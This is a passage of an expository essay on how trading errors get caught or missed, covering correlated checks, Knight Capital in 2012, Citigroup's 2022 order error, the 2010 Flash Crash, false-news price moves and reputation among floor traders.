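At Salomon and Mizuho, the digits were correct but stood for the wrong thing. A clerk who read back only "eleven million" would have been told it was correct. To catch the error, the clerk would have had to say "eleven million shares" or, better, work out the value and ask whether the customer really wanted to sell several hundred million dollars' worth.

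### The arithmetic of several checks

Suppose three people check every order, and each misses 10 percent of mistakes. If their misses are independent, one person's failure to spot a mistake does not make the next person any more likely to miss it. The share of mistakes that gets past all three is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Out of 10,000 mistaken orders, 10 get through. But if all three people miss exactly the same mistakes, the second and third checks add nothing, and 1,000 get through.

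Most real checks fall between these extremes. Suppose all three people always miss the same 5 percent of mistakes, such as numbers with the wrong unit, and each also misses about 5.3 percent of the rest, for a total of 10 percent each. Even if those other misses are independent, about 501 of the 10,000 mistaken orders get through, fifty times as many as with full independence. Of these, 500 are the kind that everyone misses, so a fourth person who also misses that kind would catch at most one or two more.

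Trading floors were good at catching mistakes in recording a deal, because the traders on each side made separate records and a slip in one would usually show up when the two were compared. They were less good at catching a mistake in the customer's instruction. The telephone clerk, the runner and the broker all worked from that instruction, so each could pass the mistake on unchanged. Several AI reviewers that share the same errors have the same weakness.

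### Limits, warnings and kill switches

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers who send orders directly to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) summarises its requirements. A broker must have controls that stop orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

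Trading firms limit orders with hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which display a warning that the trader can dismiss. Soft blocks are useful because some unusual orders are intentional, and a low hard limit would stop those too. But a soft block works only if the trader reads the warning and takes it seriously.

If a bad order gets past these limits, a firm can use a kill switch to cancel all its waiting orders at once. The European Union's MiFID II rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A kill switch cannot undo trades already made, but an exchange may cancel them if they were clearly erroneous. American exchanges did this after 6 May 2010, when shares in the utility Exelon fell from about $40 to 41 cents (Los Angeles Times, *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies*, 2010).

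Traders in a pit could already agree to cancel, or "bust", an out-trade if, for example, they had recorded different delivery months. But a rule for cancelling trades at absurd prices is much less help to a firm that has bought far too many shares at ordinary ones. It also takes trades away from people who may have dealt in good faith and made other decisions based on those trades.

Automation has made a firm's own checks more important, because outsiders now see less of a large order. Mahoney and Rauterberg, in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*, explain that large investors used to give such orders to a broker. Now they split them into many pieces and send the pieces to different trading venues. Someone who trades against one piece cannot tell that the whole order is a thousand times too big.

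### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in American listed shares. It used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router began sending millions of orders that no customer had asked for.

The SEC traced the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, and the signal still switched it on at the server the technician had missed.

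Starting at 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

After trading opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

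Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these trades were coming from.

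Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have prevented this. The emails could also have prevented it if Knight had included them in its monitoring. Staff had almost an hour and a half to act on them, but someone needed to be responsible for reading them and to know what "Power Peg disabled" meant. Once the market had opened, staff needed permission to disconnect the router without first understanding what was wrong with it. A confused floor broker could stop trading, and he could never have made 1,500 trades a second.

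Cancelling trades was unlikely to rescue Knight. In 37 of the 154 stocks, Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10 percent, but many of its other trades probably took place at prices that looked normal.

Knight had an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) described the case over the 2012 failure as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it.

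### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

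The trader did check the total. But the data feed for the index price was not working, so the software used a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58 million, which matched the figure the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

The software then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader could dismiss them all together without reading them. One of these soft warnings, at the bottom of the list, concerned the total value of the order. Because market data was missing, it stated only that the software could not find the total. Both this warning and the trader's own check, which looked like separate safeguards, had failed for lack of data.

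The trader dismissed the warnings. A final window then showed the value of the orders that remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA gives figures for what happened to the order:

| What happened | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept it | 7 | $7 billion |
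| Trading system suspended it after it began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped or suspended about 94 percent of the order by value, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day, which gave people time to step in. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

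A hard block on total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the allowed move from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

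The people who monitored trading did not catch the mistake either. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually dealt with outside clients. That desk took no action on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were busy telephoning other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

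The trader found the error by accident, during an informal check on a colleague's work. According to the PRA, the trader opened a risk report at 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, to make sure that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report should have shown the bank about $1.1 billion ahead in shares, but it showed a rapidly growing position of $800 million in the other direction. Cancelling the order took several attempts and was not complete until 9:10:30.

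A better warning might have helped, but the final window had shown the trader a total more than 3,000 times too large. The trader had just checked the order and had reason to think it was right. Someone who had not typed the order would have had a better chance of noticing the error, especially if the software required that person's approval and showed a total calculated from different data.

Traders at Citigroup had also become used to dismissing warnings. In November 2020, one closed a warning about price limits because traders saw it often. This time the warning was correct, because a software update had applied the limits to the wrong orders. Citigroup's auditors had reported in August of that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. After the 2022 error, the bank introduced a hard block on total value in London and restored the 5 percent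 price limit. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

The PRA also describes a failure at Citigroup that began in January 2021, when the bank switched off some controls in its order router because another system already performed the same checks. A software bug also switched off several others, including the one that detected duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The bank's monitoring staff saw no alerts, because the control that should have produced them was off. An outside exchange was the first to notice. The router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup stopped them.

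Adding a person does not always help, as Citigroup found in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to place a buy order and a matching sell order at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff on the electronic trading desk saw the rejected buy order, split it in two, and sent the first part back with no price limit. They noticed only after the market closed that the exchange had also rejected the sell order. The purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The trader had never told the desk that the two orders belonged together. Citigroup improved its software and promised to train the two teams to communicate about large orders.

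## Judging whether a price makes sense: the floor and the Flash Crash of 2010

While Citigroup's mistaken order was running in 2022, some of the bank's staff telephoned other desks and searched the news to find out why European shares were falling. They were doing what sociologists call sensemaking, which is working out what an order, a price move or an odd event means before acting on it. Sensemaking matters even when nobody has made a mistake. A buyer would like to know whether a genuine order to sell a million shares comes from a fund that needs cash or from someone who has heard that the company is in trouble.

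People on trading floors had several ways to judge whether a price made sense. By 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, most share trading took place away from any floor. That day is therefore a test of how useful those methods had been.

### Voices, names and "looks"

The sound of an order was one clue. Beunza and Millo cite the anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom, who found that traders responded differently to a fearful voice than to a confident one. Knowing who was behind an order also helped. When Beunza and Millo followed a floor broker around the NYSE in 2003, one specialist told him there was "lots of machine buying", that Morgan was selling, and that Merrill "has an interest". Traders call such remarks "color", which Flanagan (2020) describes in *Trading Loses ‘Color’* as qualitative, sometimes anecdotal information about how easily a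 trade can go through, drawn from what other traders say and do.

Names matter because a buyer worries that the seller knows something. Suppose a share trades at $20, and a buyer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the seller has learned of bad news that will cut the price to $15. To the buyer, the share is then worth

0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $15 = $19

Now suppose the specialist mentions that the seller is a pension fund that sells every quarter to pay its pensioners. If the buyer now puts the chance of hidden bad news at one in fifty, the share is worth $19.90. The seller gets a better price, and the market falls less. The people keenest to sell may be the ones who know most, a problem for buyers that economists call adverse selection. The specialist could ease it without naming the fund.

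Specialists gave out information about waiting orders in the same partial way. When Ryan told Stefano that the book was "a little heavy", he was giving him a "look". Stefano learned which way the orders leaned, but not how many there were or who had sent them. Looks were most useful for very large orders, because nobody can find a buyer for a million shares without revealing something about the sale. Wayne Wagner, a trading consultant whom Beunza and Millo quote, thought no clear line could be drawn between looking for buyers and breaching a client's confidence. The practice therefore depended on trusting the specialist, and it gave an advantage to those he chose to talk to.

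### Measuring the noise of a bond pit

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own skill. Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Is Sound Just Noise?*, tested part of it by pointing a microphone into the Chicago Board of Trade's pit for 30-year Treasury bond futures, where more than 400 people worked. The microphone sat on top of a 20-foot tower where exchange staff recorded prices. It took a reading every second on 46 trading days between May and September 1998, with a gap of almost six weeks in the middle because the researchers left their laptop's automatic sleep setting on.

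They reasoned that shouting takes effort. Traders could deal entirely by hand signal, and often did even when the pit was busy. So if the pit grew louder without more trading, traders were probably eager to trade immediately, perhaps because they expected trading to become harder.

The pit was always loud at the opening and the close, so Coval and Shumway subtracted the usual noise for each time of day. They then tested whether a rise in noise helped predict the next few minutes, after allowing for recent price changes, trading volume, moves in Dow futures and the time of day.

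Large price moves were more likely after the noise rose. In an ordinary minute, the price had a 3.7 percent chance of moving by two ticks or more (a tick is the smallest step a price can take). After noise rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how far something usually strays from its average, the chance was 4.33 percent, about a sixth higher. The effect lasted about two minutes.

Orders also moved the price further after the pit got louder. When customers bought about 390 more contracts than they sold in a minute, the price normally rose by 0.11 ticks, but it rose by 0.15 ticks if the previous minute had been one standard deviation louder than usual. Coval and Shumway also report that the risk of trading with someone better informed increased.

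These effects are statistically solid but small. Even with noise included, their model of how orders move prices explained less than 5 percent of the minute-to-minute variation. Noise predicted that trading was about to become more expensive, but by itself it did not predict whether the price would rise or fall.

The study also doesn't show what traders did with the warning. Someone who heard the pit get louder might have waited or joined the rush. The second possibility fits the argument of an essay in Limn, a social science magazine, that once traders were in a frenzy, their noise drowned out the information they needed.

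### What a data feed leaves out

In 1997 the Board of Trade moved its financial pits to a new building. The pit for ten-year Treasury notes had been next to the bond pit and was now 25 feet away. Traders in the note pit complained that they had lost their "feel" for bonds. The exchange put up television monitors with live pictures of the bond pit, but according to Coval and Shumway nobody used them. The traders already had the bond prices, and the pictures evidently did not replace the sound they used to hear from the bond pit.

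Exchanges could add sound to a data feed, but it would be hard to give traders a reason to make any. In a busy pit, a broker often dealt with the first person he noticed, so traders had reason to shout, wave and jump. A matching engine chooses among orders at the same price by a fixed rule, so a trader gains nothing by looking desperate.

Electronic markets produce their own by-product, the stream of orders that traders send and cancel. In *The Sound of Silence*, Harris and Saad (2014) took up Coval and Shumway's question by testing whether changes in this stream could predict a share market's next moves. One reason to trust it less than shouting is that orders cost almost nothing to send. Limn describes how a program with 100 shares to sell can post many bids so that demand appears to be growing, then sell at the higher price and cancel the bids a fraction of a second later.

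The NYSE tried to restore some of the talk electronically. After 2008 its floor brokers carried tablets that listed who else had been trading a stock and let them exchange notes. Beunza and Millo watched a broker send a colleague a question mark and get back "just stray. sorry", meaning that the colleague had nothing useful to pass on. A broker with a tablet has to think to ask, so he misses things he would have overheard in a crowd. Managers at the exchange noticed that brokers still talked to one another in their booths but had largely stopped talking to the market makers.

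One market maker told Beunza and Millo that he used to watch a run of sales until a few buyers appeared, and would feel in his stomach that the fall was ending. By 2009 he had a program that started buying whenever a share moved more than three dollars from its average price. The program could respond to far more stocks than he could, but it would respond the same way whether a fall followed bad news or had no cause outside the market.

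### The futures market on 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, collects the official accounts of the Flash Crash in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and their full joint report on 30 September.

Prices were already falling that day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the value of buyers' waiting orders for E-Minis, the electronic S&P 500 futures, had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 the fund manager in Kansas City started the program that was to sell 75,000 contracts. It followed a simple rule, with no limit on price or time:

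contracts to sell = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program would aim to sell 900 contracts if 10,000 had traded in the past minute, and 4,500 if 50,000 had. The rule treats a busy market as a liquid one, which is usually reasonable because heavy trading normally means many people are willing to buy.

High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold much for long, and at about 2:41, when together they owned roughly 3,300 contracts, they began to sell. With few other buyers, they mostly traded with one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The fund's program counted every trade as volume, even when the same contracts were being passed back and forth, and so it sold faster. The E-Mini fell 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41, and then another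 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, CME's safeguard against chains of stop orders halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Earlier that year the same fund had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, with people entering some of the orders by hand and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes. Neither sale went through a pit, so the difference lay in how much judgement the fund itself applied. A person selling by hand would probably have noticed that each sale was getting a much worse price than the one before.

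### Who or what caused it?

The joint report treats the fund's program as central to the crash. CME objected at the time that the program accounted for only a small share of the day's trading and that its orders were legitimate. Five years later American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders made it look as though traders wanted to sell more than they did, but researchers disagree about how much the orders contributed to the crash.

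High-frequency traders attracted most of the public blame. In a survey a month later, more than 80 percent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to that day's volatility. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's detailed trading records, however, found that these firms did not cause the crash and traded on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days. They held small positions, traded a great deal, and accepted other traders' offers more often than they posted their own.

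That finding changes what "withdrawal" means in the futures market, because these firms never had much capacity to hold what others wanted to sell. Their constant trading on ordinary days only made it look as though somebody would always buy. On 6 May the fund needed buyers who would hold a lot. The study found that other traders, whom it calls opportunistic, eventually did so in return for a very large discount.

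### Shares at one cent

The fall spread from futures to shares within minutes, as traders sold shares to match the cheaper futures. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far too fast. Staff then had to work out whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and how much they could lose by continuing to trade. This sensemaking was reasonable for each firm, but the exchanges kept matching orders while it went on. A former algorithmic trader quoted in Limn remembered perhaps 30 seconds to a minute when major stocks had no bids or offers at all.

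The few remaining bids were placeholders. Market makers who had to quote prices all day could meet the requirement with a "stub quote", such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000, at which they never expected to trade. Suppose the order book for a $40 share contains bids for 100 shares at $39.90 and 200 at $38, followed only by a stub quote at one cent. If someone then enters an order to sell 500 shares at the best price available, known as a market order, the first 100 sell for $39.90 each, the next 200 for $38 each, and the last 200 for one cent each.

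Trades like that did happen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 that afternoon, sold for one cent. The matching engines had followed their rules correctly, but nobody had written a rule to check whether a price was believable. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ended stub quotes by requiring market makers to quote within a set distance of the best price.

### The NYSE's slow mode

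The NYSE did have a rule of this kind, called liquidity replenishment points, which it had introduced in 2006. If a share's price moved past a set threshold, the exchange switched the share from automatic to manual trading. The designated market maker could then hold an auction at the post.

Beunza and Millo report about 50 of these switches on a normal day and more than 70,000 on the day of the crash. They interviewed people on the floor soon afterwards. When shares of Accenture and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble began to plunge, brokers ran to the posts to confer with the market makers. People on the floor knew of no economic news that could explain the fall. A trader at the Procter & Gamble post said that orders from other exchanges were arriving six dollars below the previous price, while the NYSE's own price was one dollar below it. He said the market makers had to remember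 that "what's happening everywhere else is not real". Procter & Gamble fell as low as $39 on other exchanges but only to $56 at the NYSE.

Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades as clearly erroneous. The NYSE's lawyer, Kissane, wrote to the SEC that other exchanges had cancelled approximately 15,000 and that the NYSE had not needed to cancel any. Beunza and Millo regard this as strong evidence for keeping people on the floor. They argue that brokers and market makers could recognise that the market itself had broken down, while an algorithm that used volume as a proxy for liquidity could not. They also credit the market makers' duty to trade, since high-frequency firms without such a duty could leave the market.

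### Testing the claim

Beunza and Millo took the figure of 15,000 from the NYSE's own lawyer, who was defending her employer's design to its regulator, but it holds up. Their paper also lists the cancellations by exchange, from the regulators' preliminary report:

| Exchange | Cancelled trades |
|---|---|
| NYSE | 0 |
| NYSE Arca | 4,903 |
| Nasdaq | 12,306 |
| BATS | 1,094 |
| Direct Edge | 1,816 |

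The total is 20,119, which fits the final report's figure of more than 20,000. Without Arca, the NYSE's all-electronic sister exchange, the total is 15,216. Kissane's figure therefore covers only competitors, and the exchanges without floors together cancelled about a third more than she mentioned.

According to the joint report, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, decided to cancel only trades priced at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 p.m. level. The paper gets the threshold wrong and describes the SEC cancelling every trade more than 20 percent away from the price before the crash.

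Procter & Gamble had been trading at about $60, so only sales at $24 or less qualified for cancellation. The sales at $39 on other exchanges were about 35 percent too low, but they stood. The count of cancelled trades therefore leaves out the paper's best example of the floor doing better. The NYSE's count of zero also does not show that every price there was sensible, since a trade could have been 50 percent off without being cancelled.

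The exchanges also traded different securities. About 70 percent of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, according to the regulators' preliminary report. The NYSE floor then traded only the NYSE's own listings, and most of these funds were listed on Arca, so much of the worst trading happened in products the floor did not handle. A fair comparison would include only stocks that traded both on the floor and elsewhere, and would adjust for each exchange's volume in each stock. The Procter & Gamble prices are a comparison of this kind, but for only one company.

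The hardest thing to establish is whether the people or the pause made the difference. Beunza and Millo point out that Arca had the same owner as the NYSE but still cancelled thousands of trades, so the NYSE's brand cannot explain its record. But Arca had neither a floor nor the switch to manual trading, so comparing the two exchanges cannot separate the effect of the floor from that of the switch.

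The number of switches suggests that much of the benefit came from the pause itself. A trading day lasts 23,400 seconds, so 70,000 switches come to about three a second, and they must have come much faster during the crash. The people on the floor cannot have discussed each one, so in most cases the benefit must have come from briefly stopping the automatic matching, which gave other orders time to arrive. CME's experience supports this explanation. The E-Mini had no floor, and five seconds is too short to hold an auction or make a telephone call, yet its price turned after the pause. One turning point is weak evidence, though, and the price might have recovered at that moment anyway.

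The account from the Procter & Gamble post remains the best evidence that judgement mattered as well. A pause gives the market time, but somebody still has to decide that $56 is a better price than $39 and be willing to buy at $56. The trader who described this worked on the floor and spoke when everybody already knew that prices had recovered. Researchers could settle more of the question by comparing stocks in which the slow mode lasted long enough for a person to step in with stocks in which it ended almost at once.

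### Did the slow mode make things worse elsewhere?

A pause at one exchange can protect its own prices but harm the wider market. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that one of the six working hypotheses in the regulators' preliminary findings was that the NYSE's replenishment points had worsened the situation because no other exchange used them. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had aggravated the disruption.

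Under Regulation NMS, other exchanges had to respect the NYSE's quotes only while a computer could trade against them immediately. When the NYSE switched a stock to manual trading, brokers' software could bypass the NYSE and send a sell order to an exchange with hardly any bids. Someone selling Procter & Gamble shares might then get $39 while people at the NYSE post were talking about prices in the fifties.

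According to Kissane's letter, the NYSE handled 26 percent of trading between 2:30 and 3 p.m., compared with 21 percent on earlier days, so it had not simply left the market. But that half-hour includes the minutes before the crash and much of the recovery. The NYSE could have been largely absent when prices were lowest and still have had a high share over the whole period. Minute-by-minute figures would be a better test.

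Both sides could be partly right. The pause probably helped investors whose orders reached the NYSE floor and may have hurt some whose orders went elsewhere. The single-stock pauses that exchanges adopted after the crash avoid this conflict because they apply on every exchange at once.

### False news

Prices sometimes move on public news that is false. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, or about 1 percent, within roughly three minutes. Some trading firms had programs that traded on headlines, but nobody has established how much of the selling came from these programs and how much from alarmed people.

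Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had happened. Associated Press staff said that the account had been hacked, and the White House press secretary confirmed that the president was unhurt. By about 1:13 p.m. the Dow had regained nearly all its loss. Some readers had doubted the message from its wording alone, since the agency would normally have written "President Obama". A trader who knew the agency's style, or who wondered why no other news organisation had the story, had reason to wait. But the fall lasted three minutes, which left little time for such thoughts. Anyone who sold at the bottom had no right to get the shares back, because prices never moved far enough from normal for the trades to count as clearly erroneous.

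The second case took longer to correct, although more people handled the news. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling sharply because of President Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m., accounts on X (formerly Twitter) posted that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4 percent earlier that morning, was briefly up more than 3 percent. The White House called the report "fake news" within about half an hour of the first posts, and the gain disappeared. Market-wide trading halts could not have slowed the rise, because they apply only to falls.

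People in two newsrooms could have stopped that headline, but they gave it more credibility instead. A trader who saw it on CNBC and then from Reuters might reasonably have counted two sources, though both reports traced back to the same posts. Asking whether the claim was plausible would not have helped either, because it was plausible. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause in most of the new tariffs, with China excluded. The way to catch the error was to look for the original statement. When a Fox News interviewer asked Hassett about a 90-day pause on television earlier that morning, he said only that the president would decide.

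## Reputation and the policing of conduct

A specialist who told a broker that the order book was "a little heavy" took a risk, since the broker could have used the hint to trade ahead of the waiting orders. The broker took a similar risk when he described his own order before handing it over. Both could be open because they dealt with each other daily at the same post, and could punish a lie or return a favour without anyone's permission. They could also use the same ties to overcharge customers who were not on the floor.

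### Refusing to deal

Traders punished misconduct mainly by refusing to trade with the offender. *Floor Rules* (2024), a book about how financial markets govern themselves, uses cases from the Chicago Board of Trade to contrast official rules, which can be enforced with fines or prison, with unwritten ones, which are enforced by ostracism. A pit trader earned money only if others would deal with him, so ostracism could ruin him even though he still had the right to stand in the pit.

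In 1984 the sociologist Wayne Baker published a study of the crowds that traded stock options on the floor of a major exchange. Beunza and Millo recount that market makers there expected one another not to sell while prices were falling, and punished violations by "freezing out" the offender. This custom may have slowed some falls, but it also protected the value of the other market makers' holdings, and customers who bought during a fall may have paid too much.

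Baker also found that options with larger crowds had much more volatile prices, although standard economic theory predicts that prices become more stable as more traders take part. In *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes*, Granovetter (2005) reports Baker's explanation that each trader dealt with a limited number of people he knew, because he could see, hear and remember only so many. This number was no higher in popular options. In the largest crowds, communication became difficult, and the crowd at times split into cliques. Volatile prices also attracted more traders, because they offer more chances of profit. Baker's statistical model found both effects.

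Large crowds should also be worse at restraining their members. Granovetter argues that people enforce norms more easily when most of them know one another, because news of an offence then travels by many routes. If each trader can keep up with 19 others, everyone in a crowd of 20 knows everyone else, but each trader in a crowd of 400 knows fewer than 5 percent of the rest. Someone who cheats one clique in the larger crowd can move to another that has not heard about it. Baker measured prices, not cheating, so his results support this argument only indirectly.

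At the NYSE, informal pressure reinforced the written rules. The sociologist Mitchel Abolafia, who spent years observing stock, bond and futures traders, found what he called "rule veneration" on the NYSE floor. Members knew the rulebook, quoted it to one another and followed it. Floor Governors were available when a conflict needed someone with authority. In a later essay on markets as cultures, Abolafia argues that traders use shared understandings both to pursue their own interests and to limit what they are willing to do.

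### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a broker can gain an amount *g* by cheating a specialist once. The specialist identifies him with probability *p* and, if so, never trusts him again. Being trusted is worth *v* a day to the broker. He values a dollar tomorrow at *δ* dollars today, where *δ* is slightly below 1, partly because he might leave the floor. If the specialist catches him, he loses *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating therefore does not pay if

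*g* ≤ *p* × *δv* / (1 − *δ*)

If trust is worth $1,000 a day, *δ* is 0.99 and the specialist always finds out, the broker has no reason to cheat for $99,000 or less. If the specialist finds out only one time in ten, the limit drops to $9,900. On an anonymous electronic market the other side rarely learns who cheated, so *p* is close to zero and this kind of restraint almost disappears.

The limit also falls when both people know they will soon stop dealing with each other. With ten trading days left, it is about $9,500 even if the specialist always finds out, and on the last day it is zero.

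Some people show more loyalty to their group than this calculation predicts. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, describes exchanges as "moral communities" that can get members to act for the common good. The organisers of the options exchange spent their own money and gave up trading profits to get it approved, with no obvious prospect of recovering either. But their efforts benefited fellow members, and they might not have made the same sacrifice for customers.

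### A test using stocks that moved

In 1992 the economists Benveniste, Marcus and Wilhelm modelled repeated dealing between brokers and specialists on the NYSE. Battalio, Ellul and Jennings (2005) summarise and test the model in *Reputation Effects in Trading on the New York Stock Exchange*. In the model, the specialist discourages brokers from hiding what they know by making the dishonest broker bear the loss. Suppose a broker sells shares while claiming that his client only needs cash, and the specialist loses $1,000 when bad news comes out. If the specialist recovers the loss by charging all 40 brokers in the stock a little more, the dishonest one pays $25. If he recovers it from the dishonest broker alone, by giving him worse prices or refusing to fill his large orders, that broker pays the full $1,000 and has much less reason to lie. The specialist can then offer everyone a narrower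 spread without earning less.

To test this, Battalio and colleagues looked for occasions when specialists and brokers stopped dealing with each other for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. Between 1999 and 2002, 1,096 stocks moved to a different room on the NYSE's floor, on six dates, because specialist firms merged or reorganised or because the exchange opened a new room. Each specialist moved with his stocks, but most brokers stayed behind, since a broker who covered too large an area would be slow to place orders. About 36 brokers had traded the average stock in the period before its move, and fewer than two of them traded it afterwards.

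The researchers paired each moving stock with a similar one that did not move, and compared their effective spreads. An effective spread is twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and offer. If the best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.04, someone who buys at $20.04 pays an effective spread of four cents.

From five days before the move to 27 days after it, the moving stocks' effective spreads were higher by an average of about 0.05 percent of the share price. At the sample's average share price of $26.80, this is just over one cent, or 19 percent of the usual seven-cent spread. The gap opened about seven weeks before the move and closed about eight weeks after it.

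It makes sense that costs rose before anyone had moved, because in the example above the limit has already fallen from $99,000 to about $29,000 with 35 trading days left. Costs rose more in stocks where traders often had private information, and in stocks that few brokers followed to the new room. Liquidity suppliers did not earn noticeably more from their trades, which suggests they raised prices only enough to cover a greater risk of deception.

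The exchange's records also showed which brokers had followed the specialist to the new room. On the first day there, these brokers paid him a median effective spread of about 0.20 percent, while newcomers paid about 0.29 percent. Five days later the two groups paid almost the same, though a gap reappeared on some later days.

Half of the brokers who followed had been trading at only one specialist's position, compared with a tenth of the others, and their trades with the specialist were about three times as large. They may have known their stocks better as well as being more trusted. Battalio and colleagues allowed for trade size, share price and trading activity, and still found that these brokers had an advantage in the stocks with the most private information. In the other stocks, the advantage disappeared after the move.

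The NYSE's switch from prices in fractions to prices in cents is unlikely to explain the result. The switch narrowed spreads generally, and nearly nine-tenths of the stocks moved within a single month at the end of 2000, shortly before the NYSE completed it. But the comparison stocks went through the same switch, and stocks that had moved in June 2000 showed a similar pattern.

These relationships brought a modest benefit. Even in the stocks with the most private information, effective spreads rose by little more than 0.1 percent of the price, and Battalio and colleagues accept that the lower costs of an electronic exchange might outweigh that. Automation also seems to have weakened cooperation among those who remained on the floor. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, found that after the NYSE expanded automatic trading in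 late 2006, effective spreads rose even on trades made entirely between people on the floor, partly because the risk of dealing with someone better informed had increased.

### Cheating the people who were not there

A broker's standing with other members did not depend much on how he treated customers. A customer in another city could not see the pit and could rarely tell a dishonest price from bad luck. He could take his business elsewhere, but he could not get the other members to shun the broker. In the formula, *p* and often *v* were small when the victim was an outsider.

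Close ties also help competitors keep prices high. Granovetter cites a study of hotels in Sydney, where friendships among managers made it easier to resist price wars, especially when the managers formed a close network. This benefited the hotels, presumably at their guests' expense.

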